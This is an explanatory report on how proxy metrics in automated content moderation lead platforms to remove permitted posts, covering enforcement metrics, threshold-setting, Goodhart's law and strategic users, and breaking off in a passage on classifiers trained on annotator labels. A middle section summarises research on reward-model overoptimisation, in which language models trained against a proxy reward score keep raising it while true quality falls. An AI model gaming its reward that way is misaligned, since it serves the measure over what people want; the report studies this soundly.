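# Over-enforcement in automated content moderation: how proxy metrics lead to the removal of permitted speech

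## How platforms enforce their rules and measure the result

Content moderation means preventing, removing or hiding some of what people post on online platforms. Services such as Facebook, YouTube and Discord publish rules about what users may post and enforce them with software and staff. Both make mistakes, leaving up some posts that break the rules and removing some that the rules allow. *Over-enforcement* means removing or penalising posts or accounts that the platform's own rules allow, and a *false positive* is a single permitted post that the platform removed.

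No platform can check every decision by hand, so managers rely on measures such as how many posts were removed, how often users saw forbidden content, and how quickly staff answered complaints. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what managers care about, which is whether the rules are applied correctly. A proxy can improve while the platform applies its rules less accurately, for instance by removing permitted posts.

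### One post through the system

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA*, it combined eight photographs of symptoms with explanations underneath, on a pink background, and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. (The Oversight Board reviews some of the moderation decisions of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which itself went by the name Facebook until 2021.)

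Most large services process an uploaded picture in a similar way. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom based on two years of discussions with six companies, describes the usual order. Software first compares the picture with a *match bank*, a store of images or videos that the platform has already judged to break its rules, and blocks the picture if it is a copy of one of them. This step matters most for known images of child sexual abuse, and companies share databases of digital fingerprints to detect them. A picture without a match normally goes live within seconds.

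Next, a model called a *classifier* scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform chooses a *confidence threshold*, and software removes any post that scores above it, sometimes before anyone has seen the post. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more permitted posts. Platforms differ in how much they rely on automated removal, and they rely on it more for some rules than for others. Ofcom cites Pinterest, where fully automated tools made 99% of spam removals in late 2022 but only 3% of self-harm removals.

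Posts that look suspicious but score too low for automatic removal go into a queue for human moderators, along with posts that users have reported. Most stay up while they wait, though the platform may show them to fewer people. Meta orders its queue by how likely a post is to break the rules, how fast it is spreading and how severe the harm could be. If a moderator finds a violation, the platform removes the post and may also stop the user from posting for a time. Users can normally appeal, and a reviewer then upholds the removal or restores the post.

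Facebook's automated systems removed the Brazilian user's picture as nudity, and the company restored it only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. The Board found that the rules expressly allowed the picture. Among other recommendations, it asked Facebook to tell users when a machine had made the decision and to ensure they could appeal to a human in certain cases.

### Purpose, text and label

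A platform's rule has a purpose, a written text, and a set of labels and scores that automated systems use to apply it. Errors can arise wherever one of these fails to match another.

According to Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, the company restricts nudity to spare people who may be sensitive to such images, particularly because of their culture or age. It also aims to keep out sexual images of minors and of people who never agreed to the sharing. The rule restricts some images of female breasts that include the nipple but allows others, such as pictures of protest, breastfeeding and mastectomy scars. It also allows educational and medical material where the intent is clear.

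A conventional classifier learns from labeled posts, not from the text of the public rule. Staff first turn the rule into longer internal guidelines, with more definitions and examples, which the platform may keep unpublished. People then apply the guidelines to many old posts and mark each one as violating or permitted. The classifier is trained to reproduce those marks on new posts, and its output is a number. It can apply a medical exception only if the examples include enough medical pictures and it can detect the features that made them medical. In the breast cancer case, the relevant feature was probably the writing inside the picture, since the Board urged Facebook to get better at detecting images with text laid over them. The rule's text allowed the picture and its purpose gave no reason to remove it, so the fault lay in what the classifier had learned.

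Facebook made a different kind of error in 2016, when it removed the 1972 photograph of a naked girl fleeing an attack on her village in Vietnam. Its written policy banned all images of child nudity at the time, so a moderator or machine that followed it exactly would have removed the photograph. Facebook restored the photograph because of its historical importance. The policy was broader than its purpose required. This report uses *intended rule* to mean the written policy read together with its stated purpose and exceptions, so that the term covers both kinds of error.

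Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), an analysis of a later case before the Board, describes Meta's enforcement of its medical exception as inconsistent. By then, the Board had also urged Meta to keep checking a statistically representative sample of its automated removals, which is the only way to find out how often automation makes this kind of mistake.

### What each number counts

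An invented example makes the usual metrics easier to compare. In one week, users post 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 break a nudity rule. The platform removes 900 of those, along with 300 medical or other pictures that the rule allows. It finds 1,140 of the 1,200 removed pictures before any user reports them. Users appeal 100 of the removals and win 50 of the appeals. Pictures that break the rule receive 8,000 of the week's 10 million views.

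| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of removals | All removed posts | 1,200 |
| Proactive rate | Removed posts that the platform found before any user report ÷ all removed posts | 1,140 ÷ 1,200 = 95% |
| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking posts ÷ all views | 8,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.08% |
| Precision | Removed posts that really broke the rules ÷ all removed posts | 900 ÷ 1,200 = 75% |
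| Recall | Rule-breaking posts that the platform removed ÷ all rule-breaking posts | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Overturn rate | Removals reversed on appeal ÷ removals appealed | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |

Now suppose the platform had left up the 300 permitted pictures, all of which software had found. Precision would rise to 100%, recall would stay at 90%, and prevalence would barely move. Removals would drop to 900, and the proactive rate would fall from 95% to about 93%. A platform that made no wrongful removals would therefore look no better on recall or prevalence and slightly worse on removals and proactive rate.

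The number of removals is the simplest metric to produce. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes such counts as cheap and easy because the moderation system already logs every action. They are also popular in public reports, since a large number shows that a company is busy. But they don't measure how many removals were right or how many violations remain, and they change whenever policy does. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Facebook's count of posts actioned for hateful content had fallen to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, after Meta stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations. That drop reflects the change in what Meta searched for and doesn't show whether the remaining removals were better or worse.

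**The proactive rate**, the share of removed posts that software found before anyone reported them, also comes from the logs. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that the rate for hate speech on Facebook rose from 23.6% when the company first reported it to more than 97% by 2021. The rate excludes violations that everyone missed and doesn't reflect how many people saw a post before it was removed. Meta's *Proactive rate* explains that if spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link and software spots the link first, the rate jumps even though detection has not improved. Rates for some rules are low by design. Meta sometimes waits for a report of bullying, for example, because moderators often cannot tell it from a joke between friends until the target complains. The formula also counts mistaken removals, so the rate rises when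 software removes a permitted post before anyone reports it.

**Prevalence** is the share of content views that are of violating content, and measuring it requires human reviewers. Meta draws a sample of views, and reviewers label the content in each one as violating or permitted. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that a figure of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity would mean that 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content, with the range being a 95% confidence interval. When violations are rare, the sample may contain too few to support more than an upper limit. YouTube and Snap publish a similar measure, the violative view rate. Prevalence reflects the purpose of moderation better than a count of removals does, because the harm a post does depends partly on how many people see it. However, it counts all violating views equally, regardless of how much harm each one does. Facebook's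 *Hard Questions* (2018) defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the harm per view, and acknowledged that the harm is much more difficult to gauge.

Measured prevalence also depends on what reviewers label a violation. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow that altered the labels. Discussing Meta's narrower hate speech policy of January 2025, the digital rights group SMEX (2025) argued that stable figures before and after a change in the definition of a violation may describe different things. The main limitation for studying over-enforcement is that wrongful removals leave almost no trace in the measure, because a removed post collects no more views.

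**Precision** is the share of removed posts that did break the rules, so it directly measures wrongful removals. To estimate it, reviewers judge a sample of removed posts again. Meta first published a global figure in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision does not count violations that the platform missed, so a platform could score very high by removing only the most blatant cases.

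**Recall**, the share of violating posts that a platform acts on, does not count permitted posts removed by mistake, so a platform that deleted every post would score 100%. It is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because someone has to work out how many violations exist, including those that nobody found. In 2019 outside experts asked Facebook for a similar figure, the content it had acted on as a proportion of all estimated violating content. Facebook replied in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that its samples of views could not supply the total. A few posts attract most of the views, posts that nobody views never enter the sample, and software removes others before they can be sampled. A reliable estimate would have required a separate labelling effort.

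**The overturn rate** takes moderate effort to measure, because reviewers produce the data as they handle appeals. TSPA calls the share of appeals that succeed the "successful appeal rate" and reserves "overturn rate" for reversals as a share of all decisions or actions. Either rate is hard to interpret. A high rate may come from a careless removal system or a careful appeals team, and a low one may mean that users have given up. In the invented week, at least 250 of the 300 wrongful removals never led to a successful appeal. The count of appeals also depends on definitions. During the pandemic Meta could not always offer a review, and its *Corrections and adjustments* discloses that from early 2020 to early 2022 the company's appeals figures excluded users who could only register their disagreement.

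### Why missed violations get more attention

Anyone can find a violation that stays online, so journalists can take a screenshot of it and regulators can ask why it is still there. When a platform removes a permitted post, often only the person who wrote it knows.

Company reporting long had the same imbalance. The first two editions of Facebook's enforcement report covered only prevalence, the amount of content acted on and the proactive rate (Plumb, 2019, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*). The third edition, in May 2019, added figures on appeals and restored posts. The same outside experts, whom Facebook had recruited to assess its metrics, put the release of accuracy rates first among their 15 recommendations. Facebook replied that an accurate decision is difficult to define because reasonable people disagree about many posts. The difficulty is real, and it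 affects precision more than prevalence, because removed posts cluster near the line between permitted and prohibited content, while most sampled views are of plainly harmless posts. But prevalence also depends on such judgements, as the Instagram figures for 2025 show, and Facebook had been publishing it since 2018. Cost is a poor explanation as well, since TSPA calls prevalence an expensive metric too.

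Outside pressure mostly pushed in the same direction. When newspapers used leaked documents in 2021 to argue that Facebook caught too little hate speech, Rosen, then its vice-president of integrity, defended the company by pointing to falling prevalence. He acknowledged that with a lower threshold for automatic removal, the company would make more mistakes against people who describe or condemn the hatred they have met, but he gave no figure for how often that already happened. Regulators have tended to focus on response time, which they can check from outside. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for example, set deadlines for removing illegal posts after a complaint. Wrongful removals sometimes become news, as the removal of the Vietnam photograph did, but most users don't have a famous picture or the support of a prime minister or newspaper.

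### Goodhart's law

The general danger of managing by a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. In moderation, the regularity might be that prevalence falls when a platform enforces its rules better. Facebook has called prevalence "the number we hold ourselves accountable to". A team under pressure to lower that number can do so by recognising violations more accurately or by removing more content that resembles a violation.

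## Why optimising a proxy can remove permitted speech

Removing more content is usually the easier of the two ways to lower prevalence, because it only requires lowering one number, the confidence threshold, whereas improving the classifier requires new labels and training. How much permitted speech this removes depends on where the threshold is set, and decision theory gives a simple way to work out where it should be.

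### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a post breaks the rules with probability p. The platform can remove it or leave it up, and either choice may be a mistake. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, and let c_FN be the cost of a false negative, a violation that stays up. Removal is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Removal is the better choice when

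(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrong removal is as bad as a missed violation, the platform should remove a post when it is more likely than not to break the rules. For a rule against swearing, a wrong removal might be four times as bad as a missed violation, so the threshold for removal would be an 80% chance that the post breaks the rule. For child sexual abuse material, a missed violation might be 99 times as bad as a wrong removal, so the threshold would be 1%. A low threshold can therefore be right, depending on how bad each error is. Someone has to judge that, because data about posts can't settle it.

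Suppose a team's target counts missed violations but not wrong removals. This sets c_FP to zero, so the threshold falls to 0 / (0 + c_FN) = 0. The team would then score best by removing every post with any chance of breaking a rule, which is nearly every post. No large platform goes that far, because users would leave and advertisers would have no posts to place ads beside. These pressures give wrong removals some weight, but perhaps too little. If the two errors are equally bad but the team gives a wrong removal only a tenth of its proper weight, its preferred threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, when it should be 50%.

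The formula treats p as a true probability, but a classifier score of 0.9 need not mean that 90% of such posts break the rules. Engineers have to check the scores against labelled posts, and check again when people start posting about something new. The formula also assumes that the platform can only remove a post or leave it up, whereas most platforms can also add a warning, show the post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. These options are less severe than removal, but setting c_FP too low still leads to over-enforcement.

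### A worked example

In this invented example, users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. A strict threshold, which requires strong evidence before a post is removed, catches 70% of the violations and removes 0.1% of the permitted posts. A loose threshold catches 90% of the violations and removes 2% of the permitted posts. For simplicity, every post gets the same number of views, so prevalence equals the share of posts still online that break the rules.

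| Policy | Violations caught | Wrong removals | Precision | Violation rate of what remains | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 1.00% | 10,000 |
| Strict threshold | 7,000 | 990 | 88% | 0.30% | 3,990 |
| Loose threshold | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 0.10% | 20,800 |
| Remove everything | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% | nothing remains | 990,000 |

A manager who follows only the violation rate will prefer the loose threshold because it cuts that rate by two thirds, even though it also multiplies wrong removals by twenty. Permitted posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so even a 2% false positive rate means many wrong removals.

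Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 2,000 more violations but also removes 18,810 more permitted posts, so fewer than 10% of the additional posts removed broke any rule. The change makes sense only if a missed violation is at least 9.4 times as bad as a wrong removal. If the two are equally bad, the change is a serious mistake. But a team that bore only a tenth of the harm from wrong removals would still make it, because the team would count the 18,810 wrong removals as 1,881, fewer than the 2,000 extra violations caught.

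As in the earlier nudity example, restoring the permitted posts would barely change the violation rate. They were removed because the easiest way to reduce the rate is to lower the threshold for removal, which also catches permitted posts. A more accurate classifier would have reduced the rate just as much without removing them. Real platforms do change their thresholds, as Meta did during the Israel–Gaza war.

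### Rewarding one task out of two

A company may give a team a target that leaves out half of the harm the team can do. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot observe the effort and has to rely on imperfect measures of the results, and some tasks have no usable measure.

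Take two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first. When both draw on the same working hours, more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly to the agent. A bonus for the measured task then pulls effort away from the unmeasured one. The best bonus rate for the employer is

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more burdensome to the agent, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task adds to the burden of extra effort on the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the agent dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²). The numerator matters more here because, if C₁₂ is positive, it makes the bonus smaller the more the employer values the task it cannot measure. Once B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂ reaches B₁,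 the employer does best to pay no bonus. A flat salary then works, provided the agent will put in some effort without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's example was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to spend less time on what the tests leave out.

Moderation teams are measured on catching violations but not on leaving permitted posts up. The two tasks compete for reviewers' time, and they conflict directly when a company sets the removal threshold, because lowering it catches more violations but also removes more permitted posts. A company can respond by weakening the reward for low prevalence or by also measuring the neglected task, for instance through precision. The result concerns employees with targets, so it applies fairly directly to moderation teams. But it describes how people respond to a given reward, and outsiders seldom know what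 a particular team's pay or promotion depended on.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

A company that counts wrong removals in its metric can still make bad decisions, because any measure differs from the goal somewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the resulting failures into four kinds. In their model, a "regulator" (anyone who makes decisions by a metric) wants outcomes that do well on a goal but can observe only a proxy, so the regulator accepts whatever scores above a cut-off on the proxy. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection breaks the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal.

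*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a platform tests fifty versions of a classifier on a small set of labelled posts and deploys the one with the highest measured precision. That version is probably both good and lucky, so it will tend to do less well on real posts. If luck and real quality vary equally among the versions, and both follow a normal distribution, a version that scored 6 points above the average is really only about 3 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind the most basic, and unavoidable because every inexact metric has some noise. It usually makes gains smaller than they look, so on its own it is a poor explanation for a large rise in wrong removals.

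*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been a simplification that fitted ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently beyond a certain point. (Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.) While a platform is still removing blatant violations, lower prevalence goes with better enforcement. Once those are gone, further reductions have to come from removing ambiguous posts. In the worked example, removing the first 7,000 violations leads to 990 wrong removals, and removing the next 2,000 leads to 18,810 more. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate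 because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Wrong removals lead to appeals and then reversals, so few successful appeals normally indicate few wrong removals. If a platform makes the appeal button hard to find, successful appeals will drop without any change in wrong removals. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, because the regulator acts on a link in the chain between the goal and the metric. A regulator can also act on a common cause of both, or change the metric directly, as a teacher might change grades.

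*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Suppose a platform treats a burst of user reports as evidence that a post breaks the rules. Once people know this, a group can get a rival's permitted post removed by reporting it together. In a variant known as the cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A moderation contractor paid for each violation it finds would have a similar reason to mark borderline posts as violations.

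These kinds often occur together, and more than one of them can produce the same low threshold. The taxonomy is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A larger test set reduces regressional error, but it does not fix a hidden appeal button or stop coordinated reporting.

### When more optimisation stops helping

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked how hard one can push on a proxy before it stops being of use. They start from the equation

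M = G + ξ,

in which M is the measure, G is the goal, and the Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the discrepancy between them.

In the worked example, suppose every error has a weight of 1. Then G is minus the total number of errors, M is minus the number of missed violations, and ξ is the number of wrong removals. Under the strict threshold, M is −3,000, ξ is 990 and G is −3,990. Under the loose threshold, M is −1,000, ξ is 19,800 and G is −20,800. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one therefore raises the measure by 2,000 and lowers the goal by 16,810.

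El-Mhamdi and Hoang imagine drawing a large number of candidates at random, such as policies, research papers or versions of a model, and keeping only the top fraction by M. They then ask whether M and G are still correlated among those kept, and how high G is on average. The answers depend on the *tails* of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. Human height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has heavy tails, since many people are ten times as rich as the average.

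Tails matter because an extremely high M must come from an extremely high G, an extremely high ξ, or both. If extreme values of ξ are much more common than extreme values of G, selecting the very highest M mostly selects large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), a later paper from the same line of work, drops the assumption that ξ is independent of G. The two papers' main results are as follows.

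| Goal G | Discrepancy ξ | What happens as selection on M gets stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of G | G keeps rising, though its correlation with M slowly fades | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent of G | G rises and then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Bounded | Power law (heavy tail), independent of G | G rises, then falls back to what random choice would give | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
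| Power law | Power law, independent of G | M stays a good guide if G has the heavier tail; if ξ does, M and G can become negatively correlated | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal, correlated with G | G keeps rising, provided it varies more than ξ does | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential | Heavy tail, largest where G is small | G falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

How small a fraction can be safely selected depends heavily on whether the tails are light or heavy. Suppose a measure M has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal G. If G and ξ are both normal, M stays informative as long as the selected fraction is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. With a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is about one candidate in 50 billion, so the problem would hardly ever arise. With heavier tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest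 that keeping a fraction smaller than ε can be counter-productive. For the same correlation, ε is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Dependence between G and ξ changes how much the goal gains. For two correlated normal variables, let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal among candidates with M above a high cut-off m is approximately m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With a = 4 and b = 1, the multiplier is 0.8 when c is 0, 0.71 when c is 1, and 1 when c is −1. The average goal still rises with m in all three cases. They call this case "benign" and reserve "strong" for cases in which the average goal falls to its minimum. The 2024 paper uses "strong" for any negative correlation among the top candidates.

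In their example of a strong case, large discrepancies go together with small values of the goal, and a lighter tail on ξ makes the goal fall faster, which is the opposite of what the results for independent variables would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found a more extreme case, in which ξ has its heaviest tail where G is worst. Selecting on M can then drive the average goal towards minus infinity, even though ξ averages zero at every value of G.

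The equation applies to moderation, since any measure can be written as a goal plus a remainder, but the independence assumption fails because wrong removals appear in both G and ξ. The example also doesn't meet the condition for the benign case, because ξ changes by more than G does between the strict and loose thresholds. The tail results would apply to a platform only if someone had measured how its discrepancy is distributed. The harm to permitted speech is also limited, since a moderation system can at most delete all of it.

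In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from this mathematics, though about general-purpose AI rather than moderation. They argue that the conditions for a good outcome are so narrow that strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish how common the bad cases are, so the claim about the default rests on judgement. The claim about the breaking point is more persuasive, but it matters less for a platform that has reviewers check a sample of removed posts after each change, because the platform can reverse the change if precision has fallen sharply.

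### The reward-model experiments

The best-known measurements of how optimising a proxy first helps and then harms come from language models. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for what people want.

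In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when that score is optimised too far. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

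They used two methods. In *best-of-n* sampling the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning the model's parameters change so that it writes higher-scoring answers in the first place. For both, the researchers tracked how far the output had moved from that of the original model, using a distance d, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The gold score R followed these curves:

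- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. The gold score rises at first because the α term dominates, then falls as the β term grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n, and the score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so the later points tested the formula on data that had not been used to choose it.

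Larger proxies had a smaller β and were more robust to optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also linked their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds. If simple, well-behaved noise were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Instead it fell, and they attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They compared this with work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) on proxies that omit some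 of the features people care about, where optimisation can, under certain conditions, cause unlimited loss. That is probably the closest machine-learning equivalent of Holmström and Milgrom's unmeasured task. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial failures, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

The experiment's main weakness is that its gold model was itself trained on human choices, so the results leave out any gap between those choices and what people really want. Later work has extended the findings but has not fully addressed this weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, but it used GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey,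 reports that retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log N, K), where N is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log N, further optimisation is wasted or harmful. More data then raises the achievable gain only slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log N and so raises the gain by about 41%. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise finds that a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, but leads to catastrophe otherwise.

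In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used datasets in which several people had rated the same item to predict how much human-rated quality would improve as items with high proxy scores were given more weight. Their forecast accounts for both how well the proxy and the ratings agree overall and whether the gain begins to flatten, and it was more accurate than a forecast from overall agreement alone. Their results show that two proxies with the same average correlation can lead to different gains, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a moderation metric just because it correlates well with accuracy. They studied only gentle optimisation, so their work doesn't show whether human-rated quality eventually collapses as the gold score did.

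These experiments apply to content moderation only by analogy. In them, the optimiser writes new text and can drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. A platform only decides which posts to remove, and lowering its threshold can't produce a new kind of post. Results in the worked example also improve and then worsen, with total errors falling from 10,000 to 3,990 and then climbing to 20,800 while the violation rate keeps improving. But this would happen even if the classifier's scores were perfectly accurate probabilities, because the violation rate doesn't count permitted posts that are removed. A closer parallel would be a platform that repeatedly retrains its classifier to raise a benchmark score and ends up with a model that has learned quirks of the benchmark.

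### Users who adapt to the filter

Posts may also change because people who know about a filter write differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a related feedback loop, in which a recommendation algorithm gradually shifts its user's tastes. The designers' measure underestimated the strength of this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this toy model suggestive, not compelling.

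*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models moderation itself. Each user starts with a message x that expresses what they really think. During a harmful trend, the user can gain visibility by shifting the message towards the trend, but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the change. If the trend points in direction e and the user's penalty factor is c, the most attractive post is x + e/(2c). The user publishes that post if the filter allows it. If the filter would block it but would have allowed the original, the user moves back to the nearest version that the filter allows.

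Ahmadi and colleagues define *distortion* as the squared distance between what such users meant and what they published. In this model, a filter can never increase distortion, and it reduces distortion most when its boundary runs through the area where posts are most concentrated, because it then restrains the most users. But a boundary there also blocks a lot of content. Moving it outwards preserves more speech but restrains fewer users. In their simplest case, with messages spread evenly over a disc, the reduction in distortion first rises and then falls as the boundary moves outwards, while the share of content that stays online rises throughout.

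A designer who considered only distortion would therefore set a boundary that blocks a great deal of speech. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this by minimising distortion only among filters that would block no more than a chosen share of the posts users would ideally like to publish. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable (NP-hard) even for a filter with a straight boundary, so they use an approximate method, which they tested on synthetic data.

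The model is less relevant to over-enforcement than its subject suggests. It has no written rule and no correct label for any post, so it cannot be used to distinguish wrong removals from right ones, and its index of free speech counts only what remains online. Distortion is also different from harm. The model's constraint can still be applied to over-enforcement. A platform could minimise prevalence while keeping the share of permitted posts it removes within a published limit, which would make its trade-off public.

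### A test for the cases

The threshold formula and the multitask result give good reasons to expect over-enforcement when a target leaves out wrong removals, but they don't show that it happened on a particular platform in a particular year. Wrong removals have other causes, and a critic who already believes in Goodhart's law can use it to explain almost any wrong removal. Three questions help to distinguish proxy optimisation from the other causes.

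1. Which number was someone trying to improve?
2. Did that number improve?
3. Did wrong removals rise because of the effort to improve it, and not through a fault or an openly chosen trade-off?

Answering the first question requires evidence of a target, such as a goal in a company report, a deadline in a law or a bonus scheme. A published figure isn't enough on its own, because platforms publish many figures that nobody uses as targets. Answering the second requires the metric's definition to stay the same throughout. Instagram's measured prevalence of nudity changed in late 2025 because of how reviewers labelled posts, and a fall for that kind of reason would not show that optimisation had succeeded.

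The third question is the hardest because it requires both an estimate of wrong removals before and after, and a reason to think that the target caused the rise. The estimate should preferably come from a sample of removed posts, since appeals miss many wrong removals. It helps to check whether the platform could correct the errors without making its targets harder to meet. If it could, as when a bug or a mistaken database entry caused the removals, the case is a fault rather than an effect of the proxy. If restoring the posts means raising the threshold and letting prevalence go up again, the proxy is a much more likely cause.

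An openly chosen trade-off can involve the same threshold, but the people in charge have considered the wrong removals and openly accepted them for a stated reason. In effect, they have chosen a low c_FP instead of forgetting about it. A case can also be partly a trade-off and partly a proxy failure, as when a company announces a lower threshold but leaves the removals of permitted posts out of its calculation because it hasn't estimated how many there will be.

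By this test, Facebook's removal of a breast cancer picture in 2020 was a fault rather than a result of optimising a proxy. The Oversight Board's findings do not link the removal to a target, and a classifier that could read the text in the picture would have left the post up without letting through any more forbidden nudity.

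## Classifiers and language models that react to wording instead of the rule

A classifier can remove permitted posts even if nobody has set the moderation team a bad target, because its training relies on a proxy. Developers want the model to predict whether a post breaks the rule, but they train it to reproduce the labels annotators gave to old posts. The annotators are often crowd workers who see each post without the surrounding conversation or any information about its author.

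### What a classifier learns from its labels

Developers want a model to output the probability that a post breaks the intended rule. Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on annotators' labels would instead output the probability that an annotator marks the post as violating. Occasional random labeling errors only make its scores less extreme. But if most annotators mistake the same kind of permitted post for a violation, the model will give those posts high violation scores, and better training will make it reproduce the mistake more closely.

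Developers usually test a classifier on labelled posts that they kept out of training. Suppose annotators labelled 100 of 1,000 test posts as violating, but 20 of those 100 are permitted posts in a dialect that the annotators misread. Classifier A reproduces every label, including the mistakes, and scores 100%. Classifier B applies the rule perfectly and scores 98%, because the test counts its 20 correct decisions as errors. A developer who chooses by score will deploy A, and a fifth of its removals will be wrong.

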